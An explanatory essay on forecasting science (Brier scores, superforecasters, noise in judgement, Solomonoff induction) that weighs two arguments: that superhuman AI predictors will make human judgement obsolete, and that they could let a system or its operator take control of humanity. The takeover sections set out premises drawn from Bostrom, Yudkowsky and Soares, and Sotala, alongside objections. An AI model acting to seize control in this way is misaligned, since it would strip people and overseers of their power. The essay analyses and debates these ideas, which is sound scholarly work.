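# Could a Superhuman Prediction System Displace Humanity? The Arguments and Their Premises

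## Two arguments from superhuman prediction to human displacement

By itself, a prediction system, or predictor, only takes in information and gives probabilities for events or quantities. Statistical formulas of this kind have competed with human experts since the 1950s. In 2026, systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, roughly caught up with the best human forecasters of political and economic events. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant difference between several of these systems and its elite human forecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). In December, Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of professionals beat a team of bots by a margin that could easily be due to chance.

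According to the obsolescence argument, if machines keep improving, people should, or will, stop relying on human judgement because machines predict better. On the takeover argument, a system with far better prediction could gain control over humanity, or give that control to whoever runs the system. The two arguments are easy to confuse, but they have different premises, and a reader can accept one and reject the other.

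### Prediction systems, small and large

A predictor can be a formula with two variables. For example, a formula can multiply a defendant's age and number of earlier convictions by separate weights, add the results, and convert the sum into a probability that the person will reoffend. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* compared people's predictions of reoffending with those of COMPAS, a commercial tool for the same job, and the researchers' own logistic regression, a formula of this kind. The people were right in 64% of cases, COMPAS in 65% and the regression in 68%.

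The psychologist Paul Meehl set the rules for contests between human judges and formulas in 1954. Both sides must see the same data, and the formula must be tested on cases that weren't used to build it. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) reports that the formulas almost always tied or won. Forecasting world politics remained mostly human work for longer, because a formula needs many comparable past cases and events like the Syrian civil war happen only once.

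Language models get around some of this by reading the news, as human forecasters do. The blogger Scott Alexander described trying one such system, made by FutureSearch, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* on Astral Codex Ten. He asked how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three subagents (copies of a model that each research part of the question) and read 16 websites. After five minutes, it returned a probability of 7%, with reasons and 212 sources, for $8. A rival system returned 8.8%, and a human expert forecaster said 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the question. The outcome won't be known until 2040, and a single outcome will show very little about whether any of these forecasts was good.

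### How to score a forecast

Counting right answers is a poor way to grade a forecaster because the count depends on how hard the questions were; anyone can get 100% on whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Counting also ignores the difference between a forecast of 55% and one of 99%.

The usual remedy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives rain an 80% chance and it rains, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it stays dry, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

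Squaring looks arbitrary, but it has a purpose. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has probability q and reports p. The score the forecaster should expect is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The report does not affect the second term. The first is zero only when p equals q, so the best policy is to report what one believes. With a belief of 80%, an honest report has an expected score of 0.16, and rounding up to certainty raises it to 0.20. Statisticians call this a proper scoring rule because reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery gave the general theory in 2007, as *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes in its account of forecast scoring.

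Many natural-looking rules fail the test. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers paying a forecaster in proportion to the probability they placed on whatever happened. A forecaster who is 80% sure then earns 0.8 on average by claiming certainty, but only 0.68 by being honest. (The supplement gives 0.64, which leaves out the 0.04 earned when the less likely outcome occurs, but correcting this doesn't change the conclusion.) An AI system trained on that rule would learn to claim certainty about everything. Developers train language models on another proper rule, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome.

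Good forecasters are also calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the events to which they give an 80% chance happen. Calibration alone shows little skill. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21, despite knowing nothing about the weather beyond the average. A colleague who says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and is right about those frequencies, is also perfectly calibrated but has a better score of 0.09. The colleague can tell wet days from dry ones, an ability that forecasting researchers call resolution. A superhuman predictor is of interest mainly for its resolution, because anyone with a long enough record of its forecasts can correct for poor calibration.

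### Superforecasters

Comparisons between machines and "the best humans" need some way of finding the best humans. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed how often eminent analysts of the cold war contradicted one another, and began collecting predictions that time would prove right or wrong. The specialists turned out to be barely better than dart-throwing chimps, in the summary that Harford (2026) gives in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*

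Between 2011 and 2015, the research arm of the US intelligence community ran a series of forecasting tournaments that produced more encouraging results. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues entered a team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers worldwide and asked them for probabilities on questions such as whether Greece would still be in the European Union on a given date. The team won in all four years. Each year it picked out the most accurate 2% of its forecasters and had them work together. These were the first superforecasters, a term that now covers anyone whose record in forecasting tournaments is reliably among the best.

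Sotala (2016) writes in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that the superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data, though most of them had no special knowledge of the subjects. In the first year they scored 0.25, against 0.37 for the project's other forecasters. Those figures use an older form of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2; on the scale used above, they are about 0.125 and 0.185. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's running comparison of people and AI systems, uses another scale, on which the typical superforecaster gets 68.9 out of 100 and an ordinary person 62.8. Harford explains that someone would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% probability to each of a series of events that all then happened. That is a Brier score of about 0.097 on the scale used above, far better than the 0.25 for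 answering 50% to every question but still well short of a perfect score of zero.

### The obsolescence argument

In premise form the argument runs as follows.

1. Human judgement is noisy: different people, or one person at different times, judge the same case differently.
2. There is a standard by which this scatter counts as error.
3. Machines come closer to that standard than people do.
4. Better predictions give better decisions.
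5. The more accurate party should decide, or will end up deciding.

It follows that people should stop relying on human judgement, or will. The second premise is easy to overlook. Noise alone shows that people disagree, and a disagreement means somebody is mistaken only if there is a right answer, or at least a best estimate, that one of them missed. The fourth premise links beliefs to actions. A surgeon who learns that an operation has a 30% chance of killing the patient still has to weigh the alternatives and what the patient wants. The fifth contains two claims, and either could be true without the other. "Should" is about good practice, while "will" is a forecast about firms, governments and individuals, who may hand decisions to a machine for bad reasons as well as good ones.

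The psychologist Daniel Kahneman put the case most bluntly in remarks to a 2017 conference of economists, published as Kahneman (2019), *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*. He blamed most human error on noise rather than bias (the average error in one direction) and concluded, "You should replace humans by algorithms whenever possible." Another speaker had wanted to keep humans in charge of evaluation, which means deciding how good or bad the possible outcomes are. Kahneman disagreed, because he thought a program that watched someone's choices could learn what the person wanted and then choose more consistently than the person does. If he is right, the surgeon's patient has less to add at the fourth premise than one would think.

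Dan Schwarz, a co-founder of FutureSearch with a commercial interest in the subject, gives the "will" version. He says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that by 2030 people will look back on present-day decision-making as Stone Age thinking.

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, quote Kahneman's advice and reject it. They argue that AI extrapolates from past data, whereas people form theories about causes and run experiments that produce new data. Felin and Sako, in *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, grant that algorithms are better at estimating outcomes from past data, but they object to the fourth premise because many of the most consequential decisions concern things for which no data exist yet. Their example is Airbnb, whose founders had no evidence that strangers would rent rooms in each other's homes and had to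 build the service to find out. Mellers and colleagues object to the fifth premise. They want algorithms to assist human forecasters of world politics, and they doubt that humans will give up control there soon or that they should.

### The takeover argument

The other argument has four premises.

1. There is much room above humans: the best possible predictor would be far more accurate than the best human forecasters.
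2. Machines can reach a good part of that room.
3. A predictor can become, or people can use it as, something that acts.
4. A large lead in prediction buys decisive power.

If all four premises hold, a system with far better prediction, or its operator, could take control. The best-known precursor to this argument is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which compares humanity's future position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Bostrom writes about intelligence in general, and one premise in the argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* is that a superintelligence would have the means to bring any resources on earth, including humans, under its control. The takeover argument from prediction is meant to establish that premise from accurate probabilities alone, which makes it the more demanding of the two. Bostrom's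 argument also needs the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system's abilities do not determine its goals. In the prediction argument, goals enter with the third premise, and they can be those of a government or company using the predictor.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who with Bostrom has done most to make the general case, has also written about prediction with Nate Soares. They divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering, where steering means bringing about one outcome rather than another. Good predictors converge because they are predicting the same world, but good steerers can have opposing goals, like two equally able generals on opposite sides of a war. Yudkowsky and Soares think one cannot build a predictor that doesn't steer, at least at a superhuman level, because predicting well requires planning research, running experiments and changing course when they go wrong,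 all of which involve steering.

Kaj Sotala's paper bears on the first two premises. It partly replies to the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argued that uncertainty grows so quickly the further ahead one looks that extra computing power soon stops helping, and that this limits how intelligent anything can usefully be. Sotala accepts that these limits exist but denies that they show humans are anywhere near them. People's mental simulations seem to handle about three causal factors and six steps, while a machine might handle vastly more, follow several lines of research at once and correct its model after each failed prediction. Sotala concludes only that a rapid rise of AI systems to dominance, even within days or weeks, cannot be ruled out.

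Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, by contrast see little room to outperform humans, at least in geopolitical forecasting. They think trained people are already close to the irreducible error there, meaning the error that would remain for the best possible predictor with the information available. They also expect AI capabilities to keep rising indefinitely, but hold that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which people can keep from even a very capable system. They therefore reject the step from capability to control, and this second argument would stand even if they were wrong about forecasting.

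### Why neither argument needs the other

The obsolescence argument requires only that a machine predict better than people by enough to make switching worthwhile. Suppose the best humans score 0.097, no possible predictor could score below 0.090, and a machine scores 0.092. The takeover argument would fail at its first premise, because there is hardly any room to improve on humans, but the machine would still be accurate enough for the obsolescence argument. Price also strengthens that argument. Alexander estimates that a team of human superforecasters would take weeks to answer a question like the one about colds and charge tens of thousands of dollars. The reoffending figures suggest that even a small margin can matter. An advantage of four percentage points might be a reason to use a regression instead of a person to estimate risk, without raising any fear of a takeover.

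The takeover argument requires a machine with a large lead in prediction and some way for its owner or the machine itself to act on its forecasts. It doesn't require that human judgment be noisy or that anyone consent. Suppose people always judged the same case the same way, so that Kahneman's complaint didn't apply to them, and they all refused the machine's advice. If they knew much less than the machine about what markets, armies and voters would do next, they would still be vulnerable to an owner who could use its forecasts to trade, campaign or fight, or to a machine that could act for itself.

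People who let a predictor make their decisions give it a way to act. The more widely the conclusion of the obsolescence argument comes true, therefore, the easier it is to defend the third premise of the takeover argument, though that argument would still depend on the large lead.

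## How noisy human judgement is, and what that proves

The obsolescence argument begins with the claim that people judge the same case differently, and most of Kahneman's advice to replace them rests on that claim. In his 2017 remarks, Kahneman said that people who see the same thing twice do not respond to it the same way. An algorithm responds the same way each time, and he thought this consistency alone was often enough for it to outperform people, even when it "does not do very well". He developed the argument with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein in their book *Noise* (2021). Felin and Sako quote the book's conclusion that "mechanical prediction is superior to people".

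How much the noise in human judgement proves depends on how large it is compared with people's other errors, and on whether a machine is the best way to remove it.

### The error equation

*Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a critical review in the Michigan Law Review, describes the stopwatch game that the book uses to introduce noise. The player tries to time five laps of exactly ten seconds without looking at the watch. The scatter among the laps is noise. If they average 10.8 seconds, the extra 0.8 seconds is bias.

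The two combine in a simple way:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Noise here is the standard deviation of the judgements, which measures their scatter. The equation holds because each error can be written as b + d, where b is the bias and d is that judgement's deviation from the average judgement. The squared error is then b² + 2bd + d². The deviations average to zero, so averaging over all the judgements removes the middle term and leaves b² plus the average of d², which is noise².

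Noise therefore does damage even when the errors cancel out. An insurer that quotes one customer too much and the next too little may have the right average price, but it loses the first customer's business and loses money on the second.

Suppose an insurer's underwriters, the employees who set premiums, have a bias of 1 and noise of 3, both in thousands of dollars. Their mean squared error is 1² + 3² = 10. Removing all the noise while leaving the bias unchanged would reduce the error to 1, even if the underwriters learned nothing new about insurance.

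A machine can do this, but so can averaging. If nine underwriters price each case independently and the insurer uses their average, the squared noise falls from 9 to 9/9 = 1 and the total error is 2, which is most of the benefit without a machine. Averaging helps much less when the underwriters' errors aren't independent. If half of the squared noise comes from something all nine share, such as a misleading report in the file, averaging doesn't reduce that half, and the total error is 1 + 4.5 + 0.5 = 6.

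Consistency alone doesn't make a machine better. A perfectly consistent formula with a bias of 4 has an error of 16, which is worse than the noisy underwriters' error of 10. The formula is more accurate than the underwriters only if its bias is below about 3.2, the square root of 10.

So noise is a reason to want consistency or averaging. It is a reason to want machines only if they are cheaper or better informed than a panel of people. They are often much cheaper, as with the $8 forecast of respiratory infections. But Kahneman's second recommendation, for cases where no algorithm can take over, was to make people behave more like one by imposing routine and discipline on how they reach a judgement.

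### Noise audits

An organisation can measure its noise by having several people judge the same cases independently, which Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call a noise audit. Nobody has to know the right answer, because if two underwriters quote very different premiums for the same risk, at least one of them is wrong.

The book describes an audit at an insurance company, where underwriters priced the same realistic cases. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55% of the average of the two quotes. If one underwriter quoted $9,500, another would typically quote about $16,700.

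The book's other main example is a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges proposed sentences for the same 16 hypothetical defendants. There were only three cases in which all the judges proposed prison. The average sentence was 7 years, and the standard deviation among judges on the same case was 3.4 years, so a defendant's sentence depended a good deal on which judge got the case.

The authors call this total scatter system noise, and they divide it up. Some judges are harsher than others across the board, which is level noise. The rest is pattern noise: a judge may be lenient in general but severe on fraud, or severe on a particular afternoon. They call the lasting part of this stable pattern noise, and the part that depends on mood, weather or other accidents of the moment occasion noise. The squares add up, as they did before:

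system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

In the sentencing study, level noise and pattern noise were each about 2.4 years, and 2.4² + 2.4² is roughly 3.4². More generally, the book argues that pattern noise is larger than level noise and that most pattern noise is stable.

This is hard to reconcile with Kahneman's remark about showing people the same thing twice. Someone who gives two different answers to one question shows occasion noise, which, according to the book, is the smaller part of pattern noise. Much of the noise an audit finds is lasting disagreement between people who may each be quite consistent. That disagreement is harder to dismiss as random error, because a judge who is always severe on fraud may have a reason.

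Both audits also used cases on paper. An insurer eventually finds out what its claims cost, but no later event shows what a sentence should have been. The sentencing study therefore establishes that judges disagreed, but calling that disagreement error requires some further standard.

### Formulas against clinicians

Kahneman's most striking evidence in 2017 was what psychologists call a model of the judge. A researcher records a clinician's predictions about many patients, then fits a simple equation to predict what the clinician would say, using no data on the patients' outcomes. The equation still predicts those outcomes better than the clinician does.

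The classic demonstration is a 1970 study by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, in which 29 clinicians used personality test results to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. The clinicians' judgements had an average correlation of 0.28 with the patients' actual diagnoses (1 would be perfect and 0 useless). For equations that each imitated one clinician's judgements, the average was 0.31. Each equation applied its clinician's habits more consistently than the clinician did, and since everything in it came from that clinician, the improvement can't have come from new knowledge.

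The result is lovely but small. The psychologist Robyn Dawes later compared several kinds of formula on the same problem, and one fitted to the actual diagnoses reached 0.46. Consistency had added 0.03, and learning from outcomes added another 0.15. Consistency may have added so little partly because a model of one clinician mainly removes that person's occasion noise. It keeps the clinician's general level and any stable habits, including bad ones, that are simple enough for the equation to pick up.

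Formulas have generally predicted better than clinicians in comparisons of the kind Meehl set the rules for. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies from across health and human behaviour and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Experience did not close the gap, and clinicians did relatively worse when they had material from an interview with the patient, which one might have expected to be their great advantage. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), a later review of 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

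These reviews are good evidence for the third premise of the obsolescence argument, that machines come closer to the standard than people do, but weaker evidence that noise is the reason. A formula is usually more consistent than the clinician and also better at weighting the facts, because it was fitted to earlier outcomes. Comparing their accuracy doesn't show how much each advantage contributes. In the many comparisons where the formula is only about as accurate as the clinician, the case for using it has to rest on cost or speed.

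### How much of forecasters' error is noise

Kahneman thought most human errors were noise. In *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021), Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers tried to measure how much of forecasters' error was noise, using the tournaments that produced the superforecasters. They added information as a third component, alongside bias and noise, because forecasts can vary for good reasons.

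Their example is a game in which someone flips a fair coin twice and a forecaster gives the probability that both flips are heads. A forecaster who knows nothing about the flips should say 25% each time. One who learns the first flip should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. Another forecaster hears the result of an unrelated flip, mistakes it for the first one, and also switches between 50% and 0%. The last two have the same scatter in their forecasts. But the Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.1875 for always saying 25%, 0.125 for the forecaster who knows the first flip and 0.25 for the one who is misled. Scatter is therefore noise only if it is unrelated to the outcome, and otherwise it reflects information.

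For real events, the model assumes that everything bearing on the question adds up to a hidden total, and that the event happens if this total is above zero. Each forecaster has an imperfect reading of the total. Bias is the average reading minus the average total. Information is the covariance between the reading and the total, or how much they move together, on a scale where 1 amounts to knowing the future. Noise is the remaining variance in the reading. Satopää and colleagues estimated all three from forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled.

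| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 |

The positive bias means that ordinary forecasters expected too much change from the status quo. In the model, lower noise accounts for about half of the superforecasters' advantage, lower bias for a third and better information for a sixth. People had instead usually attributed the superforecasters' success to their skill at reading the news.

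The superforecasters were chosen for their past performance, so that comparison was not randomised. The project did, however, randomly assign some forecasters to a short course in probabilistic reasoning. The course was meant to reduce biases, such as ignoring how often similar events happen, but for people working alone it improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise.

Satopää and colleagues also estimated that removing all the noise from ordinary forecasters' predictions would cut their Brier scores by roughly half, and that removing all the bias would cut them by about a quarter. Removing the last quarter would require complete information, which means knowing the outcome in advance. By these estimates, noise is the largest single source of error, though saying it accounts for most of the error is a little strong.

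The estimate may also overstate how much consistency would help. The researchers concede that their noise term might absorb systematic effects that the model leaves out, although they tested it on simulated data to make this less likely. They also count overconfidence as noise. If every forecaster said 95% when the evidence supported only 80%, they would all agree, but the model would still classify them as noisy. More consistency wouldn't help these forecasters, who would instead need to make their forecasts less extreme.

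People can get some of the improvement by pooling their forecasts. A companion study by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as a forecast, also reduce bias and draw out more information.

The obsolescence argument only requires a machine to beat the people who now make a decision, whose judgements are often noisy and made alone. The takeover argument compares machines with the best humans, whose judgements are less noisy and who can remove some of the remaining noise by averaging their judgements. To beat them by a large margin, a machine would need much better information, or to make much better use of it.

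### Machines are inconsistent too

A regression formula always gives the same answer for the same numbers, but language models often don't, because they usually generate text partly at random. A small change in the wording of a question can also change their answer.

Google researchers measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., November 2026). They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try. When a model had to be right on repeated tries and across the variants, the average for the same five fell to 86%. With several attempts, though, these models could solve every group. They mostly had the ability but didn't use it reliably, which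 we would call occasion noise in a person.

The 86% is not a fair estimate of how consistent models are in ordinary use. The researchers started from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters little for forecasting an election. The answers were also right or wrong, not probabilities, so we can't use the exam to get a noise figure for the error equation. Still, the result refutes the simple version of Kahneman's argument, that a machine wins because it is noise-free.

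A weaker version still holds, because machine noise is easy to reduce. An operator can ask a model the same question 20 times in slightly different words and average the answers, which would be expensive to do with 20 underwriters. Averaging reduces the model's occasion noise but not the effect of its stable habits, which are the same in all 20 answers. Different models have different habits, and the two systems that forecast respiratory infections gave 7% and 8.8%. If an entire industry adopted one model, a noise audit would no longer show such disagreements, but the errors behind them would remain.

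### When disagreement is a clue

Disagreement may be more useful to investors than to insurers, who don't want two prices for one risk. *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success* (Gius, 2024) studied 67 competitions in which 1,054 judges, mostly entrepreneurs, investors and other business people, scored 2,650 young companies from 1 to 7. At least three judges scored each company, working separately from the same materials.

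These results would be alarming in a noise audit. Disagreement among judges about the same company accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, and differences between companies accounted for the other 38%. The judges scored 0.13 on a common measure of agreement, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

But the companies that divided the judges went on to do better. Among companies with the same average score, those whose scores had a 20% higher standard deviation later raised about a third more funding and were about 2.5 percentage points more likely to reach $1 million in yearly revenue. Contentious companies were no more likely to close, so they don't seem to have been merely riskier. Gius's explanation is that competitors will copy an idea everyone likes right away, so a valuable idea needs some people to think it is foolish. Like Felin and Sako, he uses the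 example of Airbnb, which some investors loved and others couldn't see the point of.

Gius points out that, for most measures of success, disagreement was informative only among companies whose descriptions of themselves were unusual. In the more conventional half, it predicted funding but not revenue or the likelihood of a sale or stock market listing, and he thinks most of it there was noise. Some disagreement also came from confusion, since it fell by about 20% in later rounds, after companies had clarified their applications. It fell by as much in competitions where entirely new judges scored the later rounds.

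Felin and Sako conclude more from Gius's study than it supports. They describe disagreement as the best predictor of a startup's success, but Gius found that the judges' average score was also a strong predictor, and he did not rank the two. They also say that AI cannot capture disagreement well, but Gius measured it with a standard deviation. A formula can use both the average score and the spread, and on his evidence it would predict better than one that used only the average.

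The study does show that an organisation can lose something by making its people agree, or by replacing them with one consistent judge. The error equation still holds, because scatter adds to the error of the individual scores even when the amount of scatter is useful information about the company. But someone has to supply the differing opinions before a formula can use them, so people still have a role, though a humbler one than making the final decision.

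### Learning from noisy people

The Michigan review's main complaint is that machines often learn from human judgements. The review accepts that a program following fixed rules is noise-free in the book's sense. But a machine-learning system works out its own rules from examples, and if those examples are past decisions by noisy people, it may learn the noise by fitting accidents in the data too closely, which is known as overfitting. If its examples come only from the harshest judges, it will be harsh every time. One might call such a system consistent, but it has exchanged noise for bias, and the review argues that this undermines the book's treatment of the two as independent sources of error.

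The review also objects to defining noise as *unwanted* variation. Removing noise is then bound to look good, but the definition skips the difficult work of deciding which variation is unwanted. When lenient and average judges disagree, for example, why do the lenient ones count as noisy? Nobody can train a machine to give ideal sentences without answering questions like this.

The economist Tom Cunningham gives the best reply to the first complaint in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023). He points out that a system trained to predict inconsistent human answers will tend to learn their average, and that the average answer has a smaller error than the average person. For example, a system fitted by least squares gets the lowest penalty when it gives the mean of the answers in the data. If the insurer trained a system on quotes from all its underwriters, with enough cases to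 avoid overfitting, the system would have their bias of 1 and almost none of their noise. Its error would be close to 1, compared with 10 for the underwriters.

This works only if the examples represent the whole group. Suppose all of the underwriters' noise is level noise, and the insurer trains the system on one person whose quotes average 3 above the group's. The system's bias is then 1 + 3 = 4 and its error is 16, worse than before. So the review is right that a careless choice of data can turn noise into bias. This is consistent with the error equation, which adds squared bias and squared noise and so allows a single change to reduce one and increase the other. Total error rises when squared bias increases by more than squared noise falls.

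The objection about unwanted variation is harder to answer, because averaging helps only if the average is what one wants. An insurer can check an averaged premium against claims, but averaging the criminal sentences chosen by 208 judges produces a compromise among their views about punishment, and a defendant could reasonably ask why it should count as correct.

Cunningham distinguishes between having a smaller error than the average person and having a smaller error than the average of people's answers. Even for predictions, his mechanism of removing noise achieves only the first, because the machine's answer is that average. To do better than the average answer, a system has to add something, for instance by drawing on specialists in each field or by finding patterns that the people who supplied its data missed. The takeover argument depends on gains of that kind, since people can average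 their answers without a machine.

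## Whether there is a best possible prediction to measure people against

The second premise of the obsolescence argument is that there is a standard by which scatter in judgements counts as error. This is easier to defend for some judgements than for others. An insurer's premiums can eventually be checked against the claims paid out, but there is no comparable check on a judge's sentences. The takeover argument needs a more demanding standard. Its first premise is that the best possible predictor would be far more accurate than the best humans, which means little until "best possible" is defined.

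### The best forecast from given information

The simplest candidate is the best forecast anyone could make from a stated body of information. Suppose that an event has probability p on that information, and a forecaster says q. The Brier score will be (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, so the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

This has the same form as the formula we used to show why honest forecasts score best, but here p is the probability that the information supports and q is the forecast. The first term is the irreducible error, which nobody with only that information can avoid. The second is the penalty for using the information badly.

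The penalty can be small. If p is 0.7, a perfect forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, only 0.04 better than the 0.25 expected from a forecast of 50%. There is more to gain when the information is stronger. If p is 0.95, the perfect forecast has an expected score of 0.0475, while a forecast of 50% still has an expected score of 0.25.

"Irreducible" is slightly misleading, because more information does reduce the error. Suppose it rains on 70% of days, and a barometer divides the days into two equal groups, with rain on 90% of one and 50% of the other. The best forecaster with a barometer scores 0.09 on the first group and 0.25 on the second, an average of 0.17, compared with 0.21 for the best forecaster without one. Someone who knew tomorrow's weather would score zero. The best possible forecast of rain therefore depends on the information available. Likewise, Narayanan and Kapoor's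 claim that trained forecasters are close to the irreducible error in geopolitics depends on what the forecasters are allowed to know. A machine could beat them by making better use of the same newspapers or by reading things they never see.

Computing time matters too. The digits of a 400-digit number determine whether it is prime, so given those digits, p is either 0 or 1. A person who says 50% has all the information needed and lacks only the means to work out the answer.

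Nobody knows p for most events that people care about, so a definition of the best forecast is of little use without a rule for turning evidence into a probability.

### Solomonoff induction

The most ambitious rule of this kind comes from a 1964 paper by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains the theory and then examines it sceptically. The predictor receives all evidence as a string of 0s and 1s and gives a probability for the next digit. It considers every computable hypothesis, meaning every program that assigns probabilities to strings. Each hypothesis starts with a weight that halves with every extra binary digit, or bit, in its program's length, so simpler hypotheses count for more. The predictor multiplies each weight by the probability the hypothesis gave to the digits seen so far, then averages the hypotheses' predictions using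 the new weights.

Suppose the string so far is 11111. The hypotheses "always 1" and "five 1s, then always 0" both fit it. If the second takes a program 10 bits longer, it gets 1/1,024 of the first one's weight. If these are the only two hypotheses, the predictor gives the next digit a 99.9% chance of being 1.

The attraction of the method is a guarantee that takes one line to prove. Write w for the starting weight of some hypothesis, μ(x) for the probability it gives to a string x, and ξ(x) for the probability given by the whole weighted mixture. The mixture includes w × μ(x) along with other terms that can't be negative, so ξ(x) is at least w × μ(x). Taking logarithms,

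−log ξ(x) ≤ −log μ(x) − log w.

The left side is the mixture's total penalty under the logarithmic scoring rule, which developers use to train language models. If a hypothesis takes 100 bits to write down, the mixture's total penalty on any string can exceed that hypothesis's by at most 100 bits, no matter how many predictions they make.

A related theorem limits the total of the (q − p)² penalties under the Brier score. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* explains that if a computable process generates the digits, the expected sum of all these penalties is finite, with a limit set by the complexity of that process. Someone using Solomonoff's method would therefore lose only a limited total amount of accuracy compared with someone who knew the true probabilities from the start.

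The guarantee is much less useful for shorter runs. Always predicting 50% loses one bit per prediction, or 50 bits over 50 predictions, so an allowance of 100 extra bits doesn't ensure that the method does any better than that. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues for the method but acknowledges that it may do worse than other methods on short sequences unless it also uses earlier knowledge.

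The weights aren't unique, either. A program's length depends on the programming language, and in a language with a one-word command for "five 1s, then always 0", the odd hypothesis becomes the simple one. Advocates reply that any language can imitate any other with a fixed amount of extra code, which matters less as the string grows. But Sterkenburg points out that for any particular string, changing the language can alter the probability by an arbitrarily large factor. The proof above also works for any positive weights, so it gives no reason to favour short programs.

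### Why no machine can be the best predictor

Nobody can run Solomonoff's method, because some programs print a few digits and then run forever without printing another, and no general procedure can identify all of them. One can compute approximations that eventually get closer to its predictions, but never learn how close they are.

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an argument that rules out any computable substitute with the same powers. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a string of 0s and 1s that it predicts badly. At each step, we check the probability the predictor gives that the next digit is 1. If it is more than 50%, we write down 0, and otherwise we write down 1. We then show the predictor that digit and repeat. The predictor never gives the correct digit more than a 50% chance, so its Brier score is at least 0.25 every time, no better than if it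 always answered 50%. But another program can predict every digit perfectly by running a copy of the predictor and applying the same rule. So for every computable predictor, there is some string on which another computable predictor does far better.

No program can construct a string that defeats Solomonoff's method, because no program can compute the method's predictions. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) concludes that incomputability is a requirement for bounded error rather than a defect.

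Advocates often suggest treating Solomonoff's method as a gold standard for real systems to approximate, but Putnam's argument also applies to any approximation that a computer can run. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) uses this to show that two standard defences conflict. When critics object that the method depends on the choice of programming language, advocates answer that all versions agree in the long run. When critics object that the method is uncomputable, advocates recommend approximations, but these needn't agree in the long run. Sterkenburg adds that any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's for some choice of language. If that is right, calling one AI system closer to the ideal than another is uninformative until someone defends a particular choice of language.

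Putnam's argument offers humans little comfort. Its recipe produces a string designed to defeat one predictor, and elections and harvests aren't usually set up that way. If a person's forecasts come from a computable process in the brain, the recipe defeats that person too. The argument does rule out a machine that is best at predicting everything. Proponents of the takeover argument can allow for this by making its first premise more modest: for some stated set of questions, information and computing power, the best achievable score is far better than the best human score.

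### Small and large worlds

Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics* helped establish modern decision theory, warned that his theory suited only what he called small worlds, where one can list in advance every possible state of affairs and what each action would lead to. Poker comes close. If a player can see six cards, four of them hearts, and needs one more heart, 9 of the 46 unseen cards will do, so the chance that the next card is a heart is 19.6%. In a large world, such as the market for a new kind of company, nobody can list everything that might happen. Larson (2025), in *The AI Enthusiast's Fantasy*, complains that research on human irrationality applies a small-world standard everywhere.

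The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued this for decades. In *Mind, rationality, and cognition* (Chater, Felin and colleagues, 2017), a published debate among psychologists and others, he and two co-authors argue that when the future is truly uncertain, nobody can calculate the optimal strategy except in hindsight, and people do well to use simple rules that ignore most of the information. One such rule for choosing between two options is to check clues from most to least reliable and pick the option favoured by the first clue that distinguishes them.

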